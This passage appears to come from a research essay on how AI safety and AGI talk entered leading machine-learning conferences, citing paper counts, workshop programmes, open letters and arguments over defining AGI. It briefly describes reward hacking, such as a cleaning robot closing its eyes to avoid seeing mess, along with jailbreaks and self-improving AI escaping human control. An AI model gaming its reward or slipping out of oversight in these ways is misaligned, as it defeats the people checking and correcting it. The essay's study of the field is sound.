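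The count of 28 papers on catastrophic risk is probably too low. Each paper received only one main topic, so a paper that searched inside a model for signs of deception could have been counted under interpretability. Another 113 papers dealt with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, which many researchers study because they expect machines more capable than themselves. Adding these, along with 37 papers on the theory of goal-directed agents, 18 on monitoring and three on models deliberately trained to misbehave, gives 199 papers, or 9%. The corpus also leaves out workshops and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Abstracts also don't always reveal the motive for the research. A researcher worried about human extinction and one who wants fewer customer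 complaints could write the same abstract about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

Most safety papers do not express a fear of catastrophe, whatever their authors' motives. When safety abstracts name something that goes wrong, they tend to use words for what the model does, such as "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", and 37% of safety abstracts mention no harm at all. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements familiar to machine-learning reviewers, such as benchmark scores. This is roughly what the separation explanation predicts, since a reviewer who thought AGI was nonsense could accept nearly all of these papers.

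Most of the safety papers in Kumpulainen and Terziyan's collection of earlier AGI literature proposed ethical frameworks or guidelines, because there was no AGI to experiment on. Researchers who started from AGI could discuss catastrophe openly, but they had nothing to measure. Those who started from existing models could run many experiments and had little professional need to mention catastrophe.

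### Risk in ordinary machine-learning vocabulary

Some researchers chose the second approach deliberately. The best-known example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI. People worried about superintelligence had argued for years that a machine with a badly chosen goal might cause a disaster while pursuing it. *Concrete Problems* took up the same worry but used a cleaning robot as its example.

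"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot may knock over a vase while moving a box because nobody told it that the vase mattered (negative side effects). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may learn to close its eyes (reward hacking). It cannot ask its owner to check every action, so it must learn good behaviour from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean (safe exploration). Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift). For each problem, the preprint reviews existing research and proposes experiments that a graduate student could run.

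The preprint mentions superintelligent agents but says that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It suggests that small accidents and very large ones may have similar causes, so work on the robot could also help with more powerful systems. Readers concerned about catastrophe could see the connection, while others could treat reward hacking as an interesting fault in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

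Much of the later literature resembles this programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ranked the words in the titles and abstracts of safety papers by a score that favours words frequent in some papers and rare in the rest. "Robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" were prominent, which they take as a sign that a significant portion of the papers concern safe reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems* probably gave a common vocabulary to work that was already increasing, rather than starting the growth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's curve turns upward in 2016, but Juric and colleagues date the rise from 2015, before the preprint existed, and a paper usually takes months to write.

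Its success shows that risk research could gain entry without AGI being accepted first. In the IJCAI figures for the same years, AGI was the subject of about one paper in a thousand. But the research that gained entry dealt with technical problems. In 2018 a researcher could publish on reward hacking without trouble, but might still have hesitated to write that it could one day kill everyone. Classifications of safety research sometimes separate technical problems from catastrophic risks too. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also at Georgetown, defines AI safety as research to identify, prevent and mitigate "unintended behavior in AI systems". Its *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* puts the papers on AI risks and futures in an appendix, as a "bonus cluster" outside the three areas of its title.

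### Comparing the growth of AGI talk and of safety research

The data on safety papers are better than the data on AGI mentions. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The AGI data consist of a doubtful fourfold rise in mentions on Google Scholar between 2015 and 2020, and a single figure of about 0.1% at IJCAI for the five years up to 2019. The two sets of data barely overlap in time and come from different corpora. Both subjects have very probably become more common, but nobody has shown that their shares rose together at the leading conferences.

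Even if a better count found mentions of AGI and AI safety rising together, any two things that increase over a decade will be correlated, and progress in AI could have driven both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the development and use of deep learning caused part of the growth in safety research, and the same successes made general intelligence seem closer. Safety's share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and most papers for 2023 conferences were submitted by about the middle of that year, so 2024 was the first full year of papers by people who had had time to study it. Chatbots gave safety researchers something to attack, inspect and retrain, and they also gave people a reason to argue about AGI.

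The influence could also run the other way. Researchers who worried about catastrophe, like Gubrud in 1997, needed a name for the machines they had in mind, and their warnings may have led people who would otherwise have avoided the term "AGI" to use it in their papers.

If AGI mentions rose first within a particular topic or country and papers on catastrophic risk followed, that would give the premise explanation some support. It would help more to count how many of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers mention AGI anywhere in the text. A low count would favour separation, while a high count would suggest that authors found the term useful, or at least harmless, when explaining why their work mattered. It would be better still to follow individual authors and see whether those who begin to write about AGI later turn to catastrophic risk more often than similar colleagues who never mention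 AGI.

Counts of accepted papers are limited as evidence on taint because they exclude rejected papers. Silva and Oduro found few papers on catastrophe in the proceedings. Reviewers may have regularly rejected such papers for sounding like science fiction, but it is also possible that hardly anyone submitted one, or that authors had learned to leave the word out before submitting. ICLR publishes its reviews and many of the papers it rejects, so someone could compare acceptance rates for safety papers that do and do not mention AGI, and read what the reviewers objected to. The papers would differ in other ways too, so a gap in acceptance rates might reflect weaker experiments rather than reviewers' objections to the term.

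## Conference programmes and open letters: what the field sanctions in public

Conference organisers have a limited number of rooms and a few hours in the main hall, so they have to decide which subjects deserve more attention. Reviewers, who judge one paper at a time, are not asked to do this. Conference programmes are public and dated, as are the open letters that researchers sign. Both give some idea of what a researcher can say in front of colleagues without embarrassment.

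### Who decides what goes on the programme

Machine-learning conferences appoint a new team of researchers to run them each year instead of keeping a permanent editor. To assemble its 2026 team, NeurIPS (2026) first recruited senior members, who had typically done a similar job at an earlier conference, and then consulted them about the remaining appointments. The board advised on every choice. The organisers are therefore mostly established researchers whom other established researchers trust.

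Workshops are the easiest way onto the programme. ICML proposals are two pages long, and two workshop chairs made the whole selection for 2026 without outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report receiving 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before. They cut these to about 70 that they thought would all have made great workshops, but the venue had room for only 44. They settled the final list over several video calls and admit that their "personal taste as scientists" played a part.

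The other two conferences ask reviewers for help. ICLR (2026) collected 417 reviews from 74 people and accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals. NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers and accepted 102 of 477 proposals, spread across sites in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In 2024 it accepted 56 of 204 (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). The chairs of both conferences also considered the balance of topics before making the final choice.

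A workshop on AGI shows that some researchers wanted one enough to organise it, and that a few chairs and reviewers were willing to accept it. The absence of a workshop shows much less, because an outsider can't tell whether the topic was rejected or never proposed. ICML turned away roughly 26 proposals that its chairs admired, and its announcements list only the accepted ones.

An invited talk is a stronger sign of respect for the speaker. The organising committee picks only a few people, six in NeurIPS's *2025 Invited Speaker Lineup Announced* (2025), and they speak in the main hall. But the invitation doesn't commit the organisers to the speaker's opinions.

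A conference commits itself further when it opens a new track or adds a subject to its call for papers, because it must then find reviewers who know the area, and will probably need them again the next year. NeurIPS did this in 2025 for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. In an October post listed by NeurIPS (2025), the organisers called the track "inaugural" and described the year as a pilot. ICML had already published position papers that summer, including one by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues against treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. These tracks matter for catastrophic risk because they accept arguments without experiments, and they are equally open to people who think the danger is real and people who think it is imaginary.

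NeurIPS had nine sponsors in 2006 and more than 120 in 2024, according to Interaksyon's *When AI vies with Taylor Swift as the hot ticket in town*. Sponsors pay for a conference but do not review its papers, so their presence is mainly evidence of commercial interest.

Other events are held to coincide with a conference but are not part of its programme. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, announced a meeting in San Diego on 3 December 2025, timed to overlap with the first day of NeurIPS. NeurIPS warns that it has not authorised any event missing from its website. The meeting is evidence of what some researchers would travel to discuss, but it should not be counted among NeurIPS's own choices.

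### AGI on the programme from 2024 to 2026

On 11 May 2024, ICLR held a workshop in Vienna called "How Far Are We From AGI", one of 20 that the chairs accepted from 103 proposals. In the description published by ICLR, the organisers called AGI "the north star of AI research since its inception", an idea that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attacked a year later. The organisers invited papers on seven themes, including earlier attempts at AGI, the limits of large language models, and economic effects. Safety shared a theme with ethics and regulation, so papers on catastrophe were welcome, but as one interest among many.

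Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote at the AGI community's own conference in 2014, when well-known researchers who wanted to discuss AGI usually had to go there as guests. By 2024 he could discuss it at ICLR, one of machine learning's leading conferences. ICLR's *Panel discussions* (2024) lists him and Yejin Choi, both prominent in mainstream machine learning, among the panellists.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, spoke at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December 2024 because a 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence learning, written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had won a Test of Time award. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the award honours papers from ten years earlier that shaped the field. *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (The Express Tribune, 2024) reports Sutskever's prediction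 that AI would become less predictable as it got better at reasoning. A post on the forum LessWrong, *an observation on self play*, recalls that the talk also outlined a future with superintelligent AI. Sutskever chose what to say about the future, so the invitation doesn't show that NeurIPS wanted a talk on superintelligence.

The NeurIPS organisers did invite a talk with "SuperIntelligence" in its title the following year. On 3 December 2025, Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, presented a design for an agent that never stops learning and explained how superintelligence could arise from its experience. The talk's abstract on the NeurIPS website does not mention danger. Like Bengio, Sutton had given a keynote at an AGI conference, his in 2010.

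That afternoon the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk in the same hall called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" She argued that pessimists and optimists are both wrong to treat AGI as the decisive moment. In her view, existing AI is good enough to wreck the ways people establish accuracy, effort and sincerity, and she expects this to be extremely destabilising. Her example was the printing press, which led to religious wars despite benefits few would dispute. According to the premise explanation, AGI has to seem plausible before an audience will listen to talk of disaster. Tufekci drew a large audience for a warning about social upheaval while arguing that AGI was the wrong place to look for it, although she was not warning of extinction or machines beyond human control.

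ICLR 2026, in Rio de Janeiro, had two relevant workshops, both on 26 April. The organisers of one, P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, told participants to set aside whether AGI would happen and to ask which research would still be worth doing afterwards. Their description for ICLR invites readers to suppose that AGI becomes "ubiquitous, reliable, and affordable". An AGI that everyone can rely on has not caused a catastrophe, so the organisers assumed away much of the danger in the same sentence in which they accepted AGI as a premise.

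The other workshop was on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites it as a sign that academic venues have taken up the subject, but places it at ICML. The workshop is on ICLR's official programme, and no such title is on ICML's list.

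Gubrud mentioned recursive self-improvement in 1997 while discussing military catastrophe, and for years the people who discussed it were mainly those who thought about superintelligence. The organisers of the ICLR workshop on the subject presented it as engineering, writing on their ICLR page that it was "becoming a concrete systems problem". Their examples include language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts and robots that patch their own control software. The organisers included the veteran AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and employees of Meta, Tencent and ByteDance, and Meta and Tencent also sponsored the event. They accepted 110 papers, whose titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* range from automated AI research to agents that learn to give more attractive academic presentations.

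Safety had a small place in this plan. ICLR's official abstract sorts contributions under five headings, none of which is safety, though the organisers say they want to discuss how to govern self-improving systems. Their own page adds a sixth heading, "alignment, security, and safety", which they explain as long-term stability and the risk of regression, meaning that a system might get worse after changing itself. A researcher could therefore attend all day without hearing that such a system might escape human control.

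The later 2026 programmes have nothing comparable. No ICML workshop title mentions AGI, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. One of the conference's invited speakers co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which argues, as its title suggests, that AI is a normal technology. None of the 102 titles for the NeurIPS workshops, which run from 11 to 13 December, mentions the three terms either. The closest is probably the "Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research" in Sydney.

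### How to count the titles in a programme

Counting workshop titles gives firmer evidence than a list of examples, and ICLR is convenient for this because it publishes complete lists for three consecutive years. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024* (Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues) lists 20 workshops, and *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues) lists 40. The 2026 programme also has 40.

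Whoever counts the titles must set the rules first, or they will be tempted to adjust them. A title counts towards AGI if it contains "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". It counts towards safety in the narrow sense if it contains "safety" or any form of "align" that refers to how AI behaves. The wider safety count adds titles that contain forms of "trust", "secure", "reliable" or "responsible". Each title counts at most once in a column.

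| ICLR | Workshops | AGI | Safety, narrow | Safety, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 0 | 2 (10%) |
| 2025 | 40 | 0 | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 2026 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |

Safety became more common on either count, while AGI did not. But the numbers are small, and a single title changes the share by 2.5 percentage points in 2025 and 2026 and by 5 points in 2024. The AGI column also depends on which terms are counted. Counting "human-level" would add a 2025 workshop on robots "with Human-Level Abilities". Counting "self-improving" and "self-improvement" would add the 2026 workshop in Rio and one from 2025 described in ICLR's *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*. The 2025 organisers were responding to a shortage of good text on the internet, and by self-improvement they meant training models on data that models had generated. With all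 three workshops included, the share is 5% in every year.

The word "alignment" needs even more care. Each year ICLR has had a workshop on representational alignment, the study of whether brains and AI systems encode information in similar ways. The table leaves the workshop out because its subject has little to do with making AI follow human intentions. The workshop's organisers counted 303 papers on that subject among submissions to ICLR 2024 and 688 among those to ICLR 2026, so an automatic search for "alignment" would find more and more of them.

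The selection rules also affect the wording of titles. In 2024 IJCAI still had a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence Safety". In its call for 2026 workshops, ICML advised applicants against such a general topic, because "AI Safety" might interest many people but would not make a proposal stand out. The chairs also preferred new themes to long-running ones. A subject can therefore disappear from titles because it has become ordinary, so a count of titles will understate how well established safety is. By the narrow rule, safety appears in three of ICML's 44 workshops in 2026 and four of the 102 at NeurIPS, one of which is about child safety.

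No ICLR title in the three years contains both an AGI term and a safety term. The descriptions of the five workshops in the narrow safety column for 2026 do not mention AGI, extinction or loss of human control. One concerns fairness, and another concerns making image, video and molecule generators respect constraints and users' preferences. This resembles the pattern in published papers, where discussion of safety grew in terms used for present-day systems, and it fits the separation explanation better than the premise explanation. But titles and descriptions cannot show what people discussed at the workshops, and people worried about catastrophe could easily meet people worried about fraud at a workshop on the security of AI agents.

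### Open letters from 2015 to 2025

Conference organisers choose subjects on behalf of other people. Someone who signs an open letter speaks only for themselves, and can speak more plainly.

The early letters were cautious. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published one that called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention AGI, and researchers who did not fear catastrophe could sign it comfortably. Thousands of people signed, including DeepMind's founders.

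In March 2023 the same institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, Bengio among them, wrote about "human-competitive intelligence" and losing control of civilisation. They used "artificial general intelligence" only to identify a statement by OpenAI. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The sentence did not specify what kind of AI might cause extinction, so people who disagreed about AGI could all sign it.

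Later statements were more specific. Scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, as Field and colleagues report. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

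### The statements of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They write that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they don't ask anyone to stop.

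The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Amodei and two other signatories, Chris Olah and John Schulman, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint that set extreme scenarios aside. Ten years later, all three signed a warning about losing control. AI had improved enormously in the meantime, which supports the common-cause explanation. They had also become senior figures who no longer needed the approval of anonymous reviewers, so their change of tone is poor evidence about what a doctoral student can safely write.

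Dawn Song co-organised the 2024 workshop on AGI and the 2026 ICLR workshop on the safety and security of AI agents, and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice president at Meta. One person's career can't show whether an interest in AGI leads to concern about risk, but tracing the organisers and speakers of all these workshops could show how many later signed.

In September a smaller group published a white paper on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster once it can do AI research. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the white paper's authors include Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. They estimate that a developer whose AI had reached expert level at research could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, and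 in one of their scenarios a year's progress takes a few weeks. They say this is far from certain, because computing power could run short, training runs take time, and each improvement might yield less than the last. They want companies to report incidents, outside evaluators to test powerful systems, and governments to have ways of pausing some of the work.

The white paper has to defend an argument in detail, whereas people can sign a short statement after a minute's thought. But a paper by a few famous authors shows less than a mass-signed letter about how widely people are willing to speak. One of them, Hinton, had already been warning about AI in public since at least 2023.

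Less famous researchers also spoke that month, in videos collected by Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The participants insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, so they evidently expected the suspicion that the taint explanation predicts. They also complained that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution, so an employee can apparently talk about extinction on camera and still feel that the work counts for less inside the company.

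None of these statements shows how common the concern is. Nobody has published how many employees saw *Pacing the Frontier* and declined to sign, and some of them may have fully agreed with it but disliked petitions or feared their managers. Signatories can also have different reasons for signing. One Google engineer added a comment about avoiding "catastrophic harms from AGI", while another signatory compared AI to electricity and wanted companies to introduce it more carefully.

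The statement also leaves out university researchers, because only company employees could sign. It can therefore only indirectly affect how seriously academics take catastrophic risk. A professor may find the subject more respectable when chief scientists discuss it openly, or may conclude that it is a topic for companies with products to sell. Field and colleagues found that the academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

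### Whether "AGI" has given way to other words

The main text of *Pacing the Frontier* refers to "automating AI research" and "automated AI development", and never to AGI. The earlier letters hardly used "AGI" either. Their organisers needed signatures from people who disagreed about the term, so they used "AI", "human-competitive intelligence" and "superintelligence". The newer phrases have not replaced "AGI". OpenAI was still using it in September 2026, and the ICLR programme included both old and new terms on the same day.

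The new phrases change the argument for catastrophic risk. Critics can answer a warning about AGI by saying that nobody can define it, or that machines still cannot do some ordinary task. A warning about automated AI research assumes only a much narrower machine, one that can write code, run experiments and choose the next experiment well, even if it is hopeless at everything else. People can also check how much of this work AI already does, and the white paper cites evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that it does a sizeable share of their engineering. A researcher who thinks AGI is a meaningless term could accept the whole argument. If these warnings get a better reception than earlier ones, acceptance of AGI may have had little to do with it.

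"Recursive self-improvement" now refers both to a research programme and to a danger. In April the term covered a paper about agents that make better presentations. In September Hinton and his co-authors used it in the white paper for a process that they warned could leave governments no time to react. Familiarity with the first meaning might make the second sound less like science fiction, but it might also make researchers wonder why anyone is alarmed.

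## Published arguments over whether AGI is a scientific goal

Researchers also argue about AGI in print, and the published papers show which positions referees consider worth discussing. In 2024 ICML accepted two opposing position papers. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale for measuring progress towards AGI. Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues at Delft University of Technology, in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, told researchers to stop announcing signs of AGI. A year later ICML accepted a paper in which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued against AGI as the field's guiding goal.

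Referees can accept a position paper without agreeing with it. Still, these acceptances show that by 2024 a researcher could argue for or against AGI at a leading conference, although only a few years earlier hardly any IJCAI papers were about the subject. Some of the most influential contributions did not go through conference review. The best-known claim to have seen early signs of AGI and the most detailed method of scoring it both appeared as preprints, and *Nature* invited the 2026 comment arguing that human-level intelligence is already here. Those works show what well-known researchers will put their names to, but conference referees may not accept the same claims.

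### What counts as evidence of general intelligence

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, posted a preprint called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They had early access to GPT-4 and tested it on tasks they made up, which were unlikely to be in its training data, rather than relying on standard benchmarks. For example, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. They concluded from the results that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete AGI.

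New tasks were a sensible response to a known problem. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, had argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, not intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he meant that a developer can give a system skill through enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check that the tasks were new. They also could not repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version that the public never received. Bubeck and his co-authors admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the preprint as one of several that came to be treated as science because they appeared in an online archive, though they had not passed peer review.

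Altmeyer and his colleagues challenged a different kind of evidence, the patterns that researchers find inside models. Other researchers had shown that a language model's internal numbers could be used to predict where a city is on a map, and called this a sign of a "world model". Altmeyer's team found similar patterns in much simpler methods, including random projection, which multiplies data by random numbers. These methods also preserved information that could predict outside variables, yet nobody had called them a step towards AGI. Such a pattern therefore can't be evidence of general intelligence by itself. The team also complained that researchers seldom state a rival explanation strong enough that their experiment could fail to rule it out. Their objection is narrower than their title suggests, because it applies only to inferring general intelligence from these patterns and doesn't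 settle how much work a model can do.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a related objection to exam scores. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she lists ways a benchmark can overstate a model's abilities. The questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or the model may work out an answer from similar questions or exploit an accidental shortcut. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good score on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could do.

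Mitchell described the wider dispute in a 2024 essay in *Science*. She wrote that many AI researchers think of intelligence as skill at achieving a goal, while people who study humans and animals tend to see it as a collection of abilities shaped by a body and its surroundings. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further. She told *Scientific American* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". In her view, different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, searching for one underlying faculty is a mistake, though a machine with enough separate abilities might still do most human jobs.

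### The case against AGI as the field's goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating AGI as a "north star", a single goal that guides the whole field. Two of the 16 co-authors are Google employees, so the dispute isn't simply between universities and companies. They describe six existing problems in AI research, which they call "traps", and argue that talk of AGI makes them worse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the most basic trap the illusion of consensus. People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, and so never argue about what the goal should be. The paper doesn't try to solve this by imposing a definition. It points out that researchers now accept "privacy" and "fairness" as contested terms, and that arguing about them is useful because it brings out differences in values. A closely related trap is to present AGI as purely technical. Defining intelligence,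 like defining health, requires deciding which abilities are desirable, the paper argues. Its example of a definition that hides this choice is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure that Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, proposed with Marcus Hutter in 2007.

They also argue that vague goals "supercharge" bad science in three ways. A researcher who borrows a word such as "imagination" for something a model does may never check whether it resembles the human ability. Papers often mix science with engineering, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tested a hypothesis or built a tool that works. Researchers also present open-ended exploration as if it had confirmed a prediction made in advance. In each case, a claim about AGI is harder to refute than a claim about, say, translation, because the claim is less clear.

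Researchers may also adopt a goal because of luck or money instead of its merits, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. They give OpenAI's definition of AGI, with its emphasis on economically valuable work, as an example, along with the race for top scores on popular benchmarks. They doubt that even ARC-AGI, which Chollet meant as a corrective, does more good than harm, because the press coverage encourages more of the same racing. Their other example of a field choosing badly is the decades in which it neglected neural networks. (Goertzel and his friends could have used the same example in 2007, when they were the ones outside the mainstream.)

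Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for treating a system's flexibility as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether it can handle data unlike any in its training, and complain that most papers don't say which they mean. Engineers normally test a product under its expected operating conditions. In a 2024 article that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system advertised as able to act in any environment.

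The remaining trap is exclusion. A machine meant to do everything for everyone would affect all communities, but few of them have a say in its design. Developers claim their systems replace experts without consulting those experts, and describe human-like intelligence without following the debates in psychology. Most universities also can't afford the computing power, so companies set the research agenda.

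Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. Funders, for example, might spread computing power over many projects instead of concentrating it on AGI. They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with easing some of the problems and concede that they can't rule out further improvements. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think no definition can remove the term's cultural associations, which let people seeking power and resources project utopias or disasters onto it.

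These problems are real, and the paper cites a large literature on them. The claim that AGI talk makes them worse has much less support, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't compare research that uses the term with similar research that doesn't. Poor benchmarks and missing hypotheses are also common in papers that never mention AGI. Someone could test the claim by checking whether papers that mention AGI define their measures less clearly than others on the same topic.

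Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject AGI as a landmark for a different reason. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, someone must still turn it into reliable products, and organisations must change how they work. On this view, building an AGI might have little visible effect at first. Their argument concerns what follows from AGI, so it would still apply if everyone agreed on a definition.

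### Attempts to make AGI measurable

Morris and colleagues responded to the confusion by asking how well a machine performs compared with people, and over how wide a range of tasks, instead of whether it is an AGI. Their performance scale has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an Expert system as good as the top 10%, and an Exceptional system as good as the top 1%, while a Superhuman system beats everyone. They compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's English writing against that of fluent, literate adults. They classify the range of tasks as either narrow or general.

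"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, an "Emerging AGI". The paper considered ChatGPT's range wide enough to count as general. It judged ChatGPT Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and performance on most tasks sets the level. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI because it outperforms the best scientists but does only one task.

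The grid also shows how far apart existing definitions are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI, based only on the range of tasks they could do. Morris and colleagues place that standard at Emerging AGI and the one in OpenAI's Charter three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. People who agree about everything ChatGPT can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

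However, Morris and colleagues provided no test. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100 percent. Their placements are therefore informed guesses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the framework in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to the framework's all-or-nothing treatment of generality and propose five degrees instead.

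In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they propose a way to score systems against that standard. They use ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total and is divided into smaller parts. Vision, for example, consists of perception (4%), making images and videos (3%), visual reasoning (2%) and scanning a complicated picture (1%). A person tries the tasks on the system and adds up the points, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

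Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on their measure of AGI. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but only four for vision and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. They warn that developers disguise such gaps with workarounds. For instance, a model that can read a very long document at once appears to remember it, but has to read it again next time.

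Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that can't retain anything new should get credit towards general intelligence for being fast. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but this doesn't fit well with a score that adds the parts together. If they multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5 would get zero. For this reason, they recommend publishing the full profile as well as the total.

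*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out rules for judging claims about AGI, says the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act without them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels framework and argues that existing tests neither cover all of human cognition nor compare machines properly with people. These are ordinary scientific criticisms of a measurement method, and anyone who makes them accepts that AGI might be measurable, which Gopnik denies.

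### Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. The four researchers, from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argue that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines by the same standard. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Language models had also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to prove theorems.

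Critics say that a machine that never sets its own goals can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues offer the Oracle of Delphi as a counterexample, since it spoke only when asked a question. They also reject the view that intelligence needs a body, arguing that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent.

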